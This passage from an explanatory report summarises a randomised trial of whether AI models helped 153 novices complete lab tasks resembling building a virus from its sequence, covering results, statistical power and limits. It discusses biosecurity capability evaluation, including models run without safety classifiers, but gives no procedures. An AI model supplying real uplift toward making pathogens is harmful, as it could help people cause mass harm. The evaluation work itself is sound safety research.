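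**In the laboratory.** *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues outlined. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

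The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, this difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

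After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. With the numbers they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 600 participants, by a standard calculation.

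The laboratory work probably contributed to the gap between the two trials' results, but the trials also differed in many other ways. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements and the look of healthy cells better than text does. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, an error that a novice cannot easily notice.

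Neither trial tested a model that evaluators had fine-tuned on generated data. A trial could compare people using the 45% and 49% versions of the model in the example, but if 153 people were too few to detect a doubling of the odds, a 4-point gain on a written test would almost certainly make too little difference to detect. It would be more realistic to compare the first and last versions in the table, on shorter tasks that more people finish.

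The results also apply mainly to novices. Zhang's graduate researcher could phrase better questions and recognise more of the wrong answers, and so might gain more from a better model than the novices did. But the researcher might also gain less, because he or she could do much of the laboratory work without help. In hacking, the user's skill can matter less because the model may do the work itself, as Kimi K3 did on the simulated network once the evaluators had given it access.

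Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could increase the effect. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.
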